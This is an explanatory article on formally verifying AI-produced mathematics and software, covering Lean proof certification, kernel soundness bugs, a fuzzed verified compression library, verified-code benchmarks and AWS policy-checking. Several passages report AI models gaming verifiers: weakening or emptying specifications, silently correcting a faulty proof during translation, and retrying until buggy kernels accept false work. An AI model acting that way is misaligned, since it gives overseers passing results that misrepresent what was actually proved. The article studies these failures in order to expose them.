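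Lean proofs usually build on Mathlib, a library of nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors. Formalization used to be slow. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days.

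### Four questions about a checked proof

A report that Lean accepted some code doesn't settle whether a theorem is true. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explained why in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post that appeared eight days before the Riemann proof. The post sets out four questions to ask, especially if an AI wrote the code:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
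2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that exact statement, without altered definitions or added axioms?
4. Could a bug in Lean have let a false proof through?

The certification, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), answers each question in turn.

### Matching the formal statement to the informal one

The formal statement is the specification, so Lean can't check whether it expresses the intended theorem. Buzzard's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A natural first attempt in Lean is "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ". Lean accepts this as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

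This mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement unless Lean has a bug. A mistake that leaves the statement true but easier to prove is more dangerous. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) gives a deliberate example. It alters the Goldbach conjecture, which says that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis replaced the requirement that the two primes add up to the target with one that uses Lean's subtraction of natural numbers, which stops at zero, so 6 − 20 equals 0. The primes 3 and 3 then meet the new requirement for every even number from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks on a public checking site correctly accepted the proof, because the altered statement is true.

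The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because people had already written the formal statement. It concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which are closely related to the distribution of the prime numbers. In Mathlib's version, if the function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, then the real part of s is ½. Lean's natural numbers include zero, which helps here because n = 0 gives −2, the first of the known zeros −2, −4, −6, … that the hypothesis leaves out. The statement also excludes 1 because a Lean function must have a value everywhere, even where the zeta function is undefined. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced this statement, which experts in number theory and Lean have vetted.

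Many statements need far more supporting code. Mathlib lacks some of the concepts in the Hodge conjecture, an unsolved problem in geometry, so a proposed formal statement of it depends on over 10,000 lines of additional code. In October, the company Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups, including 26 exceptional "sporadic" ones. The file containing the statement imports over 250,000 lines, and about 5,600 of them hold definitions that a reader would have to check. These lines belong to Tau Ceti, a library whose code AI contributors write and review under human direction, according to Lean's website. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully.

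Buzzard considers the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right. If a definition described the wrong group, the correct group would be missing from the list and the classification would be false, so no proof could exist. But a proof wouldn't reveal a definition that accidentally covers extra groups, because the statement would still be true, though weaker than the real theorem.

The Lean code released with a paper sometimes proves a different statement from the paper's main theorem. *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), from Proofs and Prompts, reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026 and that its models had worked on each for an average of three hours. By the Xena post's count, 290 of the results come with Lean code, but for about 38 of these (13%) the code doesn't state the main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity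 conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more than it did, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published before it had finished some of the formalizations. Still, a reader who sees only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that Lean has checked its main theorem.

### Compiling 17 million lines

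Compilation is routine for short proofs but not for the largest ones. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its Fermat proof, he ran it in a sandbox because unfamiliar code could in theory delete his files. His computer quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. The company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled there.

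Andrew Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files of Alpöge's proof compiled without errors on the day of its release. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled it and produced identical copies of the exported proof, a 61.6-gigabyte file. Anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the checks on that file, which is more memory than most people own but an amount a university can easily provide.

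### Altered definitions and extra axioms

新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026) explains that someone could make a false proof look valid by quietly changing a definition or adding an axiom. The code is 17 million lines long, so nobody can rule out such tampering by reading it.

Nobody has to read all 17 million lines of Alpöge's code to know what it proves. For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean community wrote a short file that states the theorem and imports only Mathlib. Two separate tools compared this statement with the theorem that the code proves, and both confirmed that they are the same. Unusual definitions elsewhere in the code don't change what the theorem means, because they affect only its proof.

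Lean can also list every axiom a theorem depends on. The Riemann proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, which include the axiom of choice. A spoof proof in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, shows why the list matters. The company found a text operation whose compiled code in Lean gave a different result from its definition. Using both results in one proof gives a contradiction, from which any statement follows, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel was not at fault. Lean lets a proof rely on the result of compiled code but records this as an additional axiom, which appeared in the list for the spoof proof. Lean's developers have since fixed the mismatch.

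### The Collatz "disproof"

Lean's kernel itself failed in July 2026. The first warning came on 22 July, when a new release fixed a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting the bug required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel. According to Lean's release notes (2026), such a program could already fake a result in cruder ways, and the bug did not affect the recommended method of checking untrusted proofs.

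Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof. So did a slightly outdated copy of nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language, Rust.

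On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour and released a corrected version the same day. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel skipped a check on one part of certain complicated data types, so an argument of the wrong type could get through. The part of Lean that processes ordinary code would have caught the mistake, but a program can bypass it and send definitions directly to the kernel. De Moura rejects blocking that route, because soundness can't depend on other software to filter the kernel's input.

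This time the recommended method was vulnerable too, according to the next Lean release notes, and neither of the main alternative kernels was a reliable backup. Nanoda performed the check that Lean's kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug, and the disproof exploited both bugs. A fix for nanoda had come out about a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. The other kernel, Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because it copied that part of the design. Carneiro was already working on a proof that lean4lean is correct, but the proof didn't yet cover the part with the bug.

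### What more kernels add

Lawrence Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, blames soundness bugs on the size of the kernel. Lean and Rocq, another proof assistant, build data types and recursive functions into the kernel. Isabelle and HOL Light derive them outside it from a few basic axioms. This is laborious, but it keeps mistakes in those parts from leading to contradictions. Paulson attributes several of Rocq's soundness bugs to how its kernel handles pattern matching in recursive functions. He says Isabelle has also had soundness bugs, though few. Joachim Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a short spike in bugs discovered in 2026, in Lean's kernels and in other proof assistants, as AI models became very good at finding them.

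Paulson also knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura reported something close to such a case, though it came from a deliberate search rather than from a false proof that someone had put forward. Daniel Selsam at OpenAI had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to search Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all the further mistakes the AI found. According to Lean release notes, Lean's developers fixed another bug in August for which nanoda did accept the bogus proof, although they believe lean4lean doesn't share the bug.

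A second kernel protects better against honest mistakes than against deliberate attempts to get a false proof accepted. An honest mistake is very unlikely to trigger different bugs in two kernels at once, but someone who wants a false proof accepted can search for one that does. An AI model that keeps trying until the kernels accept its work is doing much the same search. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to.

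A kernel with a proof of its own soundness is a stronger defence than another kernel without one. Breitner supervised Claude as it wrote con-leche, the first such kernel for Lean in Lean's own language. De Moura explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it can't accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. The guarantee also relies on the official kernel, which checked con-leche's soundness proof, and on the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. To reduce the risk from compiler bugs, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and then proved that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same algorithm. The same compiler bug is very unlikely to affect both kernels.

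Five kernels checked the Riemann proof, along with several more from other developers.

| Kernel | Language | Proved sound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | No | Accepted |
| nanoda | Rust | No | Accepted in 28 minutes |
| lean4lean | Lean | In progress | Accepted |
| con-leche | Lean | Yes | Accepted in just over 3 minutes |
| con-ron | Rust | Yes | Accepted |

At first, the copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean could neither accept nor reject the proof, because they didn't support one of its data types. This made them incomplete but not unsound, and newer versions accepted the proof. Nanoda and con-leche worked from the exported file, which contains no runnable code and so can't interfere with the program that checks it. De Moura warns that the current export method won't work for the largest projects, since one already has more than 50 million lines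 and people are proposing libraries of over a billion.

### When the written proof differs from the formal one

AI-written papers often come with a Lean version of their argument. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) objects that Lean checks only this version, which may prove the theorem in another way. Readers may wrongly conclude that Lean has checked the paper itself.

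In one test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was given a faulty proof of a simple theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked to write the same argument in Lean. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. The model returned Lean code that compiled, but it had used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who saw only that Lean accepted the "translation" would think the faulty proof was right. The translating model in the LeanSide study made the same kind of silent correction to students' work.

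This happens because the model revises its Lean code until Lean accepts a proof of the theorem, and nothing in that loop compares the proof with the original text. If the original is wrong, the model can succeed only by departing from it.

Their main example is OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that solutions can "blow up" in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid, and it published both a paper and Lean code. Bastounis and colleagues found two places where these differ:

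- **An estimate in Lemma 8.6.** The paper bounds the first m derivatives of one function by the first m + 4 derivatives of another, while the Lean code needs m + 5. To control two derivatives, for example, the paper uses six and Lean uses seven. The Lean result is therefore weaker, and the stronger one in the paper has no formal proof.
- **A bound on the effect of pressure.** The paper's bound depends on one measure of the difference between two solutions. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies from place to place. Lean reaches it by a substantially different argument, and neither bound simply follows from the other.

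Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong at either point. They say they checked these passages by hand, which was slow, and that there may be other differences.

They then argue that no AI system can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Suppose a textbook lists many equations, each with an adjustable number n. For one of them, it defines N as the smallest n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(N + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The remark is trivial if N exists and meaningless if it doesn't. No program can always decide whether N exists, even with a device that solves the halting problem, the standard example of a problem that no program can solve in general.

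For the equation x + y = n, every n has a solution (x = n, y = 0), so there is no smallest n without one, and N doesn't exist. But Lean's operation for "the smallest number in a set" returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this operation makes N equal 0 and r equal 1 without warning, and Lean accepts the result, although the original text makes no sense. Bastounis and colleagues extend the argument to show that faithful translation in general is harder than any computational problem.

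A perfect translator is mathematically impossible, but the proof gives little information about how often a good one fails on ordinary papers. A human reader couldn't settle the hardest cases either. Translation could still succeed on most examples that people care about, just as network verification can despite being NP-complete.

Evidence from practice is more worrying. In spring 2026, Meta announced that its AI had translated large parts of 26 textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 checked declarations. Hales lists this among the year's milestones, but Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who looked at individual books and disagreed. Meta reported in its paper that 56% of the target statements in one book had been formalized, but Jack McCarthy went through the book and couldn't find a formalized statement without a fatal error. The statements themselves were wrong, which is the problem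 Buzzard's first question is about. Meta had checked whether the translations were faithful, but mainly by using other AI models.

### A true theorem with an uncertain explanation

The Navier–Stokes mismatches don't invalidate OpenAI's theorem. If the formal statement is right and sound kernels accept a proof of it, the theorem is true regardless of errors in the paper, just as a valid certificate confirms a greatest common divisor even if the accompanying explanation is nonsense. Bastounis and colleagues agree: "The Lean code merely tells us that the theorem is correct". The Lean proof evidently doesn't use the stronger estimate from Lemma 8.6.

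OpenAI's description of its code is also compatible with this, since it refers to formalizations of "the results presented in" the paper and not of each step. Readers can still wrongly assume that the paper's lemmas have been checked. A mathematician who needs the m + 4 estimate for another problem can't cite the Lean code for it and has to check the paper's argument.

Some mathematicians feel that a certificate leaves out much of what they want from a proof. Benjamin Friedman, in the Proofs and Prompts essay, believes results that Lean has verified but calls this belief "basically an appeal to authority" until he has studied the argument and convinced himself. This authority is unusually open to challenge, since anyone with a large enough computer can run the kernels again or write a new one. But running them again gives no more insight into why the theorem is true. Much of the value of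 a proof of the Riemann hypothesis lies in that insight, because mathematicians hope to use the proof's ideas on other problems. The Lean and Mathlib communities ended their certification by saying they look forward to work that will help explain those ideas.

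## A verified compression library and the bugs outside its proofs

Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so its kernel can check proofs about programs. In early 2026, Claude wrote a compression library called lean-zip in Lean and proved that it restores compressed data correctly. The proofs were valid, but within two months another AI agent found two bugs that could affect the library's users.

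### What the main theorem guarantees

Compression software stores data in fewer bytes, for example by replacing a repeated passage with a reference to an earlier copy. Decompression restores the original. Many systems use a C library called zlib for this. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, De Moura (2026) describes an experiment in which his colleague Kim Morrison had Claude convert zlib to Lean with minimal guidance. Claude first wrote a readable version, which passed zlib's existing tests. It then stated theorems about the code and proved them. The last step, a faster version with a proof that it gives the same results, was still unfinished at the time.

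The main theorem guarantees that if the library compresses any data smaller than one gigabyte, at any compression level, and then decompresses the result, it returns the original. Testing could not provide this worst-case guarantee, because the number of possible inputs has about 2.6 billion digits.

The one-gigabyte limit comes from Claude's proof, not from compression itself. The proof gave the program a fixed budget of steps, known as *fuel*, that was certain to be enough for one gigabyte. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed the limit. June slides from Lean (2026) show a version of the theorem in which the caller chooses the maximum output size, and the guarantee holds for any data up to that size.

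### A program that compresses nothing

If "compress" and "decompress" both return their input unchanged, decompressing the compressed data gives back the original, so this useless program also satisfies the theorem. So does a program that adds 1 to every byte when compressing and subtracts 1 when decompressing.

The theorem is therefore a weak specification. It doesn't require the output to be smaller than the input, and no lossless compressor could achieve that for every input. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones, so two inputs would have to share an output, and decompression couldn't restore both. A specification could instead limit how much the output may grow, or require a minimum size reduction on certain kinds of data.

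The theorem also doesn't require the output to be in zlib's format. If the compressor and decompressor implement the same misreading of the standard, they will work with each other but not with anyone else's software. The theorem covers only data that lean-zip compressed, so it gives no guarantee about a damaged file or one from another program.

De Moura also reports similar round-trip proofs in lean-zip for gzip and for DEFLATE, the compression method inside both formats. *Lean 4 Roundtrip Proof Patterns*, an unsigned guide for AI agents whose examples resemble lean-zip's code, shows how such proofs can work. It proves the round trip separately for each compression method and then combines the results. It also proves which sequence of bits the compressor writes. Such a theorem would rule out the copying program, but someone would still have to confirm that the sequence is the one the standard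 requires.

Senjak (2018) wrote a mathematical specification of DEFLATE in Rocq (then called Coq). DEFLATE allows many compressed versions of the same data, so there is no single correct output to compare against. Senjak couldn't prove that the specification matched the standard, which is in English and hard to read, and instead tested the specification on a well-known collection of files.

ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a more recent example with a stronger specification, a Lean decompressor for the newer Zstandard format. The decompressor uses a table to decode each symbol. The official format description gives three sample tables for testing, but the Lean theorem covers every table the program builds. Each table must have the right size, give each symbol the right number of entries, and never lead to a nonexistent entry. For any symbol in use and any possible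 next entry, exactly one of the symbol's entries must lead there.

Several language models could prove this in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20-a-month subscription's allowance. The engineers who verified seL4, the core of an operating system, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming. The Zstandard theorem applies only when the program produces a table, so a program that never produced one would satisfy the theorem but fail the three sample tests. The finished decompressor was ten times slower than the standard tool.

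### Fuzzing the library

*Fuzzing* means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, many of them malformed, to see whether it misbehaves. In April 2026, Kiran Gopinathan, who later reported the kernel bug behind the Collatz "disproof", had Claude fuzz lean-zip. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes the experiment. Gopinathan gave Claude a copy of the library without its theorems or documentation because Gopinathan thought Claude might give up early if it knew the code was verified.

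Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours on six parts of the library, including compression, gzip decompression and ZIP extraction. It also wrote 48 test files modelled on known zlib vulnerabilities. In 105,823,818 runs, it found no memory errors in the library's own Lean code, but it found two bugs.

The first bug was in the archive parser, which reads ZIP files and had no theorems proved about it. A ZIP archive records the size of each file inside it. The parser used this number without checking it against the size of the archive, so a tiny archive with a false size could make the program run out of memory and crash.

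The second bug was in Lean's *runtime*, the software that handles memory and files for compiled Lean programs. For an extremely large request, the runtime miscalculated how much memory to reserve and could then write data past the end of it. Attackers can sometimes use such a *buffer overflow* to take control of a program. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point. A release on 14 April fixed it and, according to its release notes (Lean, 2026), added checks so that similar mistakes would cause a crash instead of an overflow.

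The clean result for the library's own code is impressive compared with the record of the C original. The change list in zlib's *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library* includes a recent fix for a function that could write up to 8 megabytes past the end of a 32-kilobyte buffer.

But the proofs probably aren't the main reason. The archive parser had no theorems, and its own code had no memory errors either. Lean prevents most such errors in any program, as do other memory-safe languages. The round-trip theorem is about whether the output is correct, which fuzzers that look for crashes don't test. The theorem also doesn't cover most of the malformed files they generate, because lean-zip didn't compress them.

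The number of runs also can't be converted directly into a failure rate. By the 3/n rule, 106 million clean tests would support a failure rate of at most about three in 100 million, but only if they were independent samples of normal use. They aren't, because fuzzers build new inputs from old ones and deliberately look for strange cases.

### The same pattern in a compiler

CompCert, a compiler for C, provides better evidence that proofs prevent bugs. A compiler translates source code into processor instructions, and CompCert comes with a proof that this translation preserves what the program does. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) outlines the method, which is to prove that each construct in the language translates correctly and then extend the result to whole programs by induction.

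In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested CompCert and other compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They checked for wrong results from the compiled programs as well as crashes, so they were testing the property that CompCert's proof covers. According to kirancodes.me, they found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation stages but did find some in its front end, which had no proof at the time.

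### What "verified" covers

On Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, some commenters objected to the title of Gopinathan's post because Lean had not proved anything false. Both bugs were outside the proofs, and fixing them will not affect whether the theorem is true. Others, including Gopinathan, replied that people run the whole program, and that someone who loses their savings to a buffer overflow won't care which layer it was in.

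The first group is right about the proofs, but the second has a good point about the word "verified", because the publicity claimed more than the theorems proved. In March, de Moura told an audience in a slide presentation, *Lean* (2026), that the AI had proved the code correct "For every possible input." The theorem on a later slide still had the one-gigabyte limit, and the archive parser had no theorems. A user who heard only that claim could reasonably have expected the library to handle a bad ZIP file.

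A more useful label would list the theorems and the parts of the code they cover. The README for kim-em's *lean-zip* gives similar detail about some other risks. For example, it warns that the streaming functions don't limit how much data they produce, so programs that decompress untrusted files need to track the output size themselves.

The runtime bug also shows that running a verified program requires more trust than believing a theorem about it. Lean's kernel is all one has to trust to believe the round-trip theorem, but relying on an actual decompressed file also means trusting Lean's compiler and runtime, the operating system and the hardware. Even if all of these work perfectly, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the computer has enough memory to finish.

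Engineers can change what they have to trust, but they can't eliminate the need to trust something. SampCert, a verified library that AWS uses to add random noise to private data, avoids Lean's compiler by using a custom program to extract the code, but engineers then have to trust that program instead.

### How often models produce verified code

Lean-zip is a single success, so it doesn't show how often models can do this. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) measured the rate across thousands of small tasks. "Vericoding" is the paper's term for writing code and a proof from a formal specification. The tasks were in Lean, Dafny, and Verus, a tool for verifying programs written in Rust. In Dafny and Verus, an automatic solver does much of the proof, and the model supplies hints. In Lean, the model has to write more of the proof itself.

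Nine models usually had five attempts at each task and received the error messages after each failure. The headline results count a task as solved if any of the nine solved it, so the best single model did considerably worse.

| Language | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

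These figures are from September 2025, and the Lean ones in particular are probably far too low for current models.

Proving existing code correct is easier than writing new code with a proof. On DafnyBench, a set of 782 Dafny programs with their proof hints removed, the best result was 68% in June 2024, and Claude Opus 4.1 reached 89% the following year. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, June 2026) reported 92.7% for a system that repeatedly revises its work in response to errors the verifier reports.

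Newer benchmarks are harder. SWE-Proof adapts the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Its specifications have a median length of 117 lines, compared with 16 for DafnyBench, according to *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026).

Success rates are also much lower on VeriContest, a set of competition problems in Rust, when a system has to produce verified code from the problem description. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) cite rates of 5.5% for GPT-5.5 and 1.9% for Claude Opus 4.7 on one part of the set. Their system, VCG, which divides the work among seven agents built on Opus 4.7, reached 7.8%. These rates are only roughly comparable because the systems had different numbers of attempts and chances to repair errors.

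### Proofs of almost nothing

A model can pass a verifier without solving the task if it weakens the specification. Bursuc and colleagues therefore locked the specifications and used software to look for known tricks, such as replacing a requirement with "true" or inserting a command that tells the verifier to skip the proof. They also watched for models opening a comment in one block and closing it in a later one, which would make the verifier ignore the specification in between, but no model tried this.

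A locked specification can still be bad. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. In roughly a quarter of the sampled successes, the model had solved a different task from the one intended.

Vempaty and colleagues show that a verifier's approval can be misleading. They used Opus 4.7 to reproduce a 2025 system that writes programs in Dafny, and ran it ten times on each of the 164 HumanEval problems. Dafny's verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those accepted had no *postcondition*, a statement of what the result must satisfy. For these programs, the verifier had proved only basic facts, such as that the program stops. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a definition in the specification.

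The cause was the prompt, which put the expected results in test cases inside the program. When Dafny verifies the code, it assumes that such tests pass, and it checks them only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues blame the use of acceptance as a measure of quality rather than the system.

One proposed automatic check rejects a program unless a postcondition refers to the specification. It takes less than a hundredth of a second, but it can reject a good postcondition that is written out in full and accept one that refers to a definition that is always true. Every verified program from VCG passes this check by design, yet 11.5% of them on one Rust benchmark and 14.8% on VeriContest failed hidden tests.

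VeriContest also uses a check called Post2Exe, which turns the postcondition into a small program and runs it on right and wrong answers. Suppose the task is to find the largest number in the list 5, 3, 7. The postcondition "the result is at least 0" accepts the right answer, 7, but also the wrong answer 0, so the check shows that this postcondition is too weak. The postcondition "no number in the list is larger than the result" rejects 0 but accepts 100, and the check will miss this unless the wrong answers include one that is too large. The full specification must add that the result is in the list.

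Developers can use the same idea in training. *SpecRL* (2026) rewards a model for writing specifications that reject wrong answers.

### Who reads the specification

If a model writes the specification, the code and the proof, all three can be consistent with each other and still be wrong. De Moura says AI may draft specifications, but people still have to read them and confirm "yes, this is what I meant". Tolmach and Klaus, who work at a verification company, warn that a model rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the theorem instead of finding the bug.

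In several studies, models wrote poor specifications. In Verus, model-written specifications left out assumptions about the input, accepted wrong outputs and rejected correct ones. Language models acting as judges missed a quarter of these failures, so a second model cannot adequately replace a human reviewer.

When the code is in another language, the reviewer must also consider that the proof may be about an inaccurate description of the program. One team asked Claude for a formal description of how the database etcd uses a method called Raft to keep its copies in agreement. Claude returned essentially the description in the original Raft paper. It passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. Lean-zip avoids this problem because its theorems are about the Lean code that people run, so they guarantee nothing about the C version of zlib.

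Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating code with a fixed set of rules instead of a language model, or at least running the program and its formal description on the same generated inputs and comparing the results. The comparison can find mismatches with little effort, but it can't prove there are none.

Another way to help reviewers is to use a simple, slow program as the specification for a fast one. De Moura wrote a three-line function that applies an operation to every item in a tree-shaped data structure, then asked an AI for a version that wouldn't run out of space on very deep trees. It returned 70 lines of code and proof. A reviewer has to understand only the three lines and the statement that both versions give the same result. For lean-zip, the readable version can serve as the specification for the faster one, but someone still has to compare the readable version with the DEFLATE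 standard.

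## Checking prose answers against written rules

A company's policy document is also a specification, but both the document and the chatbot answers that must comply with it are in ordinary English. Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), made its *Automated Reasoning checks* generally available in August 2025. The service uses language models to translate the policy and the answer into logic, and a program then works out whether the answer follows from the policy. The program's reasoning is sound, but the language models make translation mistakes.

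### From a handbook to a verdict

A customer starts by uploading a policy document, such as a staff handbook. A language model processes the document in sections and writes the document's rules as if-then statements about named *variables*. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, a variable can be true or false, a whole number, a decimal number or one value from a fixed list. Each variable has an English description, which helps the service match it to a user's words.

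People then test and correct the rules. The service links each rule to the sentences behind it and uses fixed templates to turn the logic into readable English. It also generates situations from the rules for a reviewer to mark as possible or impossible. AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) demonstrates this with a mortgage policy. A reviewer can read every rule of a short policy, but this is harder with a long one. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues), Amazon's technical paper on the method, reports that a 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables.

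When a user asks the chatbot a question, several language models (three in the paper's tests) separately translate the question and answer into *premises*, the facts of the case, and *claims*, the conclusions the answer draws. By default, all the models have to agree. A *solver*, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once, then tests each claim. It looks for a situation in which the rules and premises hold but the claim is false. If there is none, the claim follows from the policy.

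| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Valid | The rules and premises imply the claim |
| Invalid | The rules and premises imply that the claim is false |
| Satisfiable | The claim could be true or false, depending on facts not given |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules, or the rules contradict each other |
| Translation ambiguous | The models' translations disagree too much |
| No translations | The policy's variables can't express some or all of the text |
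| Too complex | The text or the logic exceeds the service's limits |

An answer with several claims gets the worst verdict given to any of them. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the service only reports this verdict, so the customer's own software has to hold back an answer that fails.

### Eighteen months, three months and "about a year"

Suppose a handbook states that full-time staff with at least 12 months' service may take parental leave. The rule becomes:

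if isFullTime and tenureMonths ≥ 12, then eligibleForParentalLeave.

A full-time employee with 18 months' service asks whether she can take leave, and the chatbot says yes. The premises are isFullTime = true and tenureMonths = 18, and the claim is that she is eligible. The rule and the premises together imply the claim, so the answer is Valid. If the chatbot had said no, its answer would have contradicted the rule and been Invalid.

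Now suppose the chatbot tells a full-time employee with three months' service that they may take leave. Most people would call this answer wrong, but the verdict is only Satisfiable, because the rule grants leave to some employees without denying it to anyone else. An Invalid verdict requires a further rule that everyone eligible is full-time and has at least 12 months' service. The company has to decide whether the handbook implies this rule, since another page might grant leave to part-time staff after two years. The distinction between Satisfiable and Invalid is easy to miss. An and colleagues used a nearly identical case as their example of an Invalid answer when they instructed a language model to judge answers for comparison.

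If an employee has worked there "about a year", models may translate the phrase differently. One might write tenureMonths = 12, and another might allow anything from 11 to 13. The answer "yes" is Valid under the first translation but Satisfiable under the second, because the employee might have only 11 months' service. Because the translations differ, the verdict is Translation ambiguous. The service returns competing translations and a situation in which they differ, and the chatbot can ask for the employee's start date.

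It would be worse if all three models translated "about a year" as 12 months, because the service would then report full confidence and a Valid verdict even if the employee had started 11 months ago. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes the same risk for software requirements, where a model can choose one of several readings without flagging the ambiguity. AWS recommends detailed variable descriptions to make the translations agree, but a description that defines "about a year" as 12 months would only make the models agree on a guess about how long the employee had worked.

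### Where the logic can go wrong

The solver's reasoning is deterministic for a given set of rules, premises and claims, and it can find cases that language models miss. In one of An and colleagues' examples, a senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough to visit a park in the low season, and the chatbot says no. A visit costs $35.75 with the ordinary senior discount, and both Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 judged the answer correct. The solver found that the visit costs $35.34 if the visitor buys $15 of park credit for $9, even though using credit reduces the discount. The verdict was Satisfiable rather than Invalid because the premises did not specify whether the visitor would use credit.

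AWS calls this step mathematically sound if the translation is correct. Both the policy and the conversation have to be translated. The service translates the policy once, and people can correct that translation before anyone relies on it. But it translates each question and answer while the user waits, and nobody reviews those translations. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in advance, but nobody can do that for a message a customer has just typed. Agreement among three models reduces errors, but all three may make the same translation error.

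*Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026), also from Amazon, tested agreement between translations on 20 statements about cloud security, such as "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated". A language model produced several translations of each statement, and experts judged the results. Choosing the translation with the most agreement was unsafe in 25% of cases, meaning that the chosen rule could let a violation through.

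Their alternative uses a solver to order the translations from strictest to loosest. It starts with a strict one and moves to a looser one only if a language model classifies the extra cases as meeting the original statement. If the model wrongly rejects them, the rule ends up stricter than necessary but still safe. The method also produces a formula that describes the remaining ambiguous cases. For example, if a handbook offered leave after "about a year", the formula might identify staff with 11 or 12 months' service as the cases the company still had to decide.

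The method was safe in all 20 cases, but the model can wrongly accept a looser rule. In a larger set of 152 statements, Acar and Goldweber inspected the choices that another model had flagged as suspect and confirmed that three were unsafe. There may have been more among the choices they didn't inspect.

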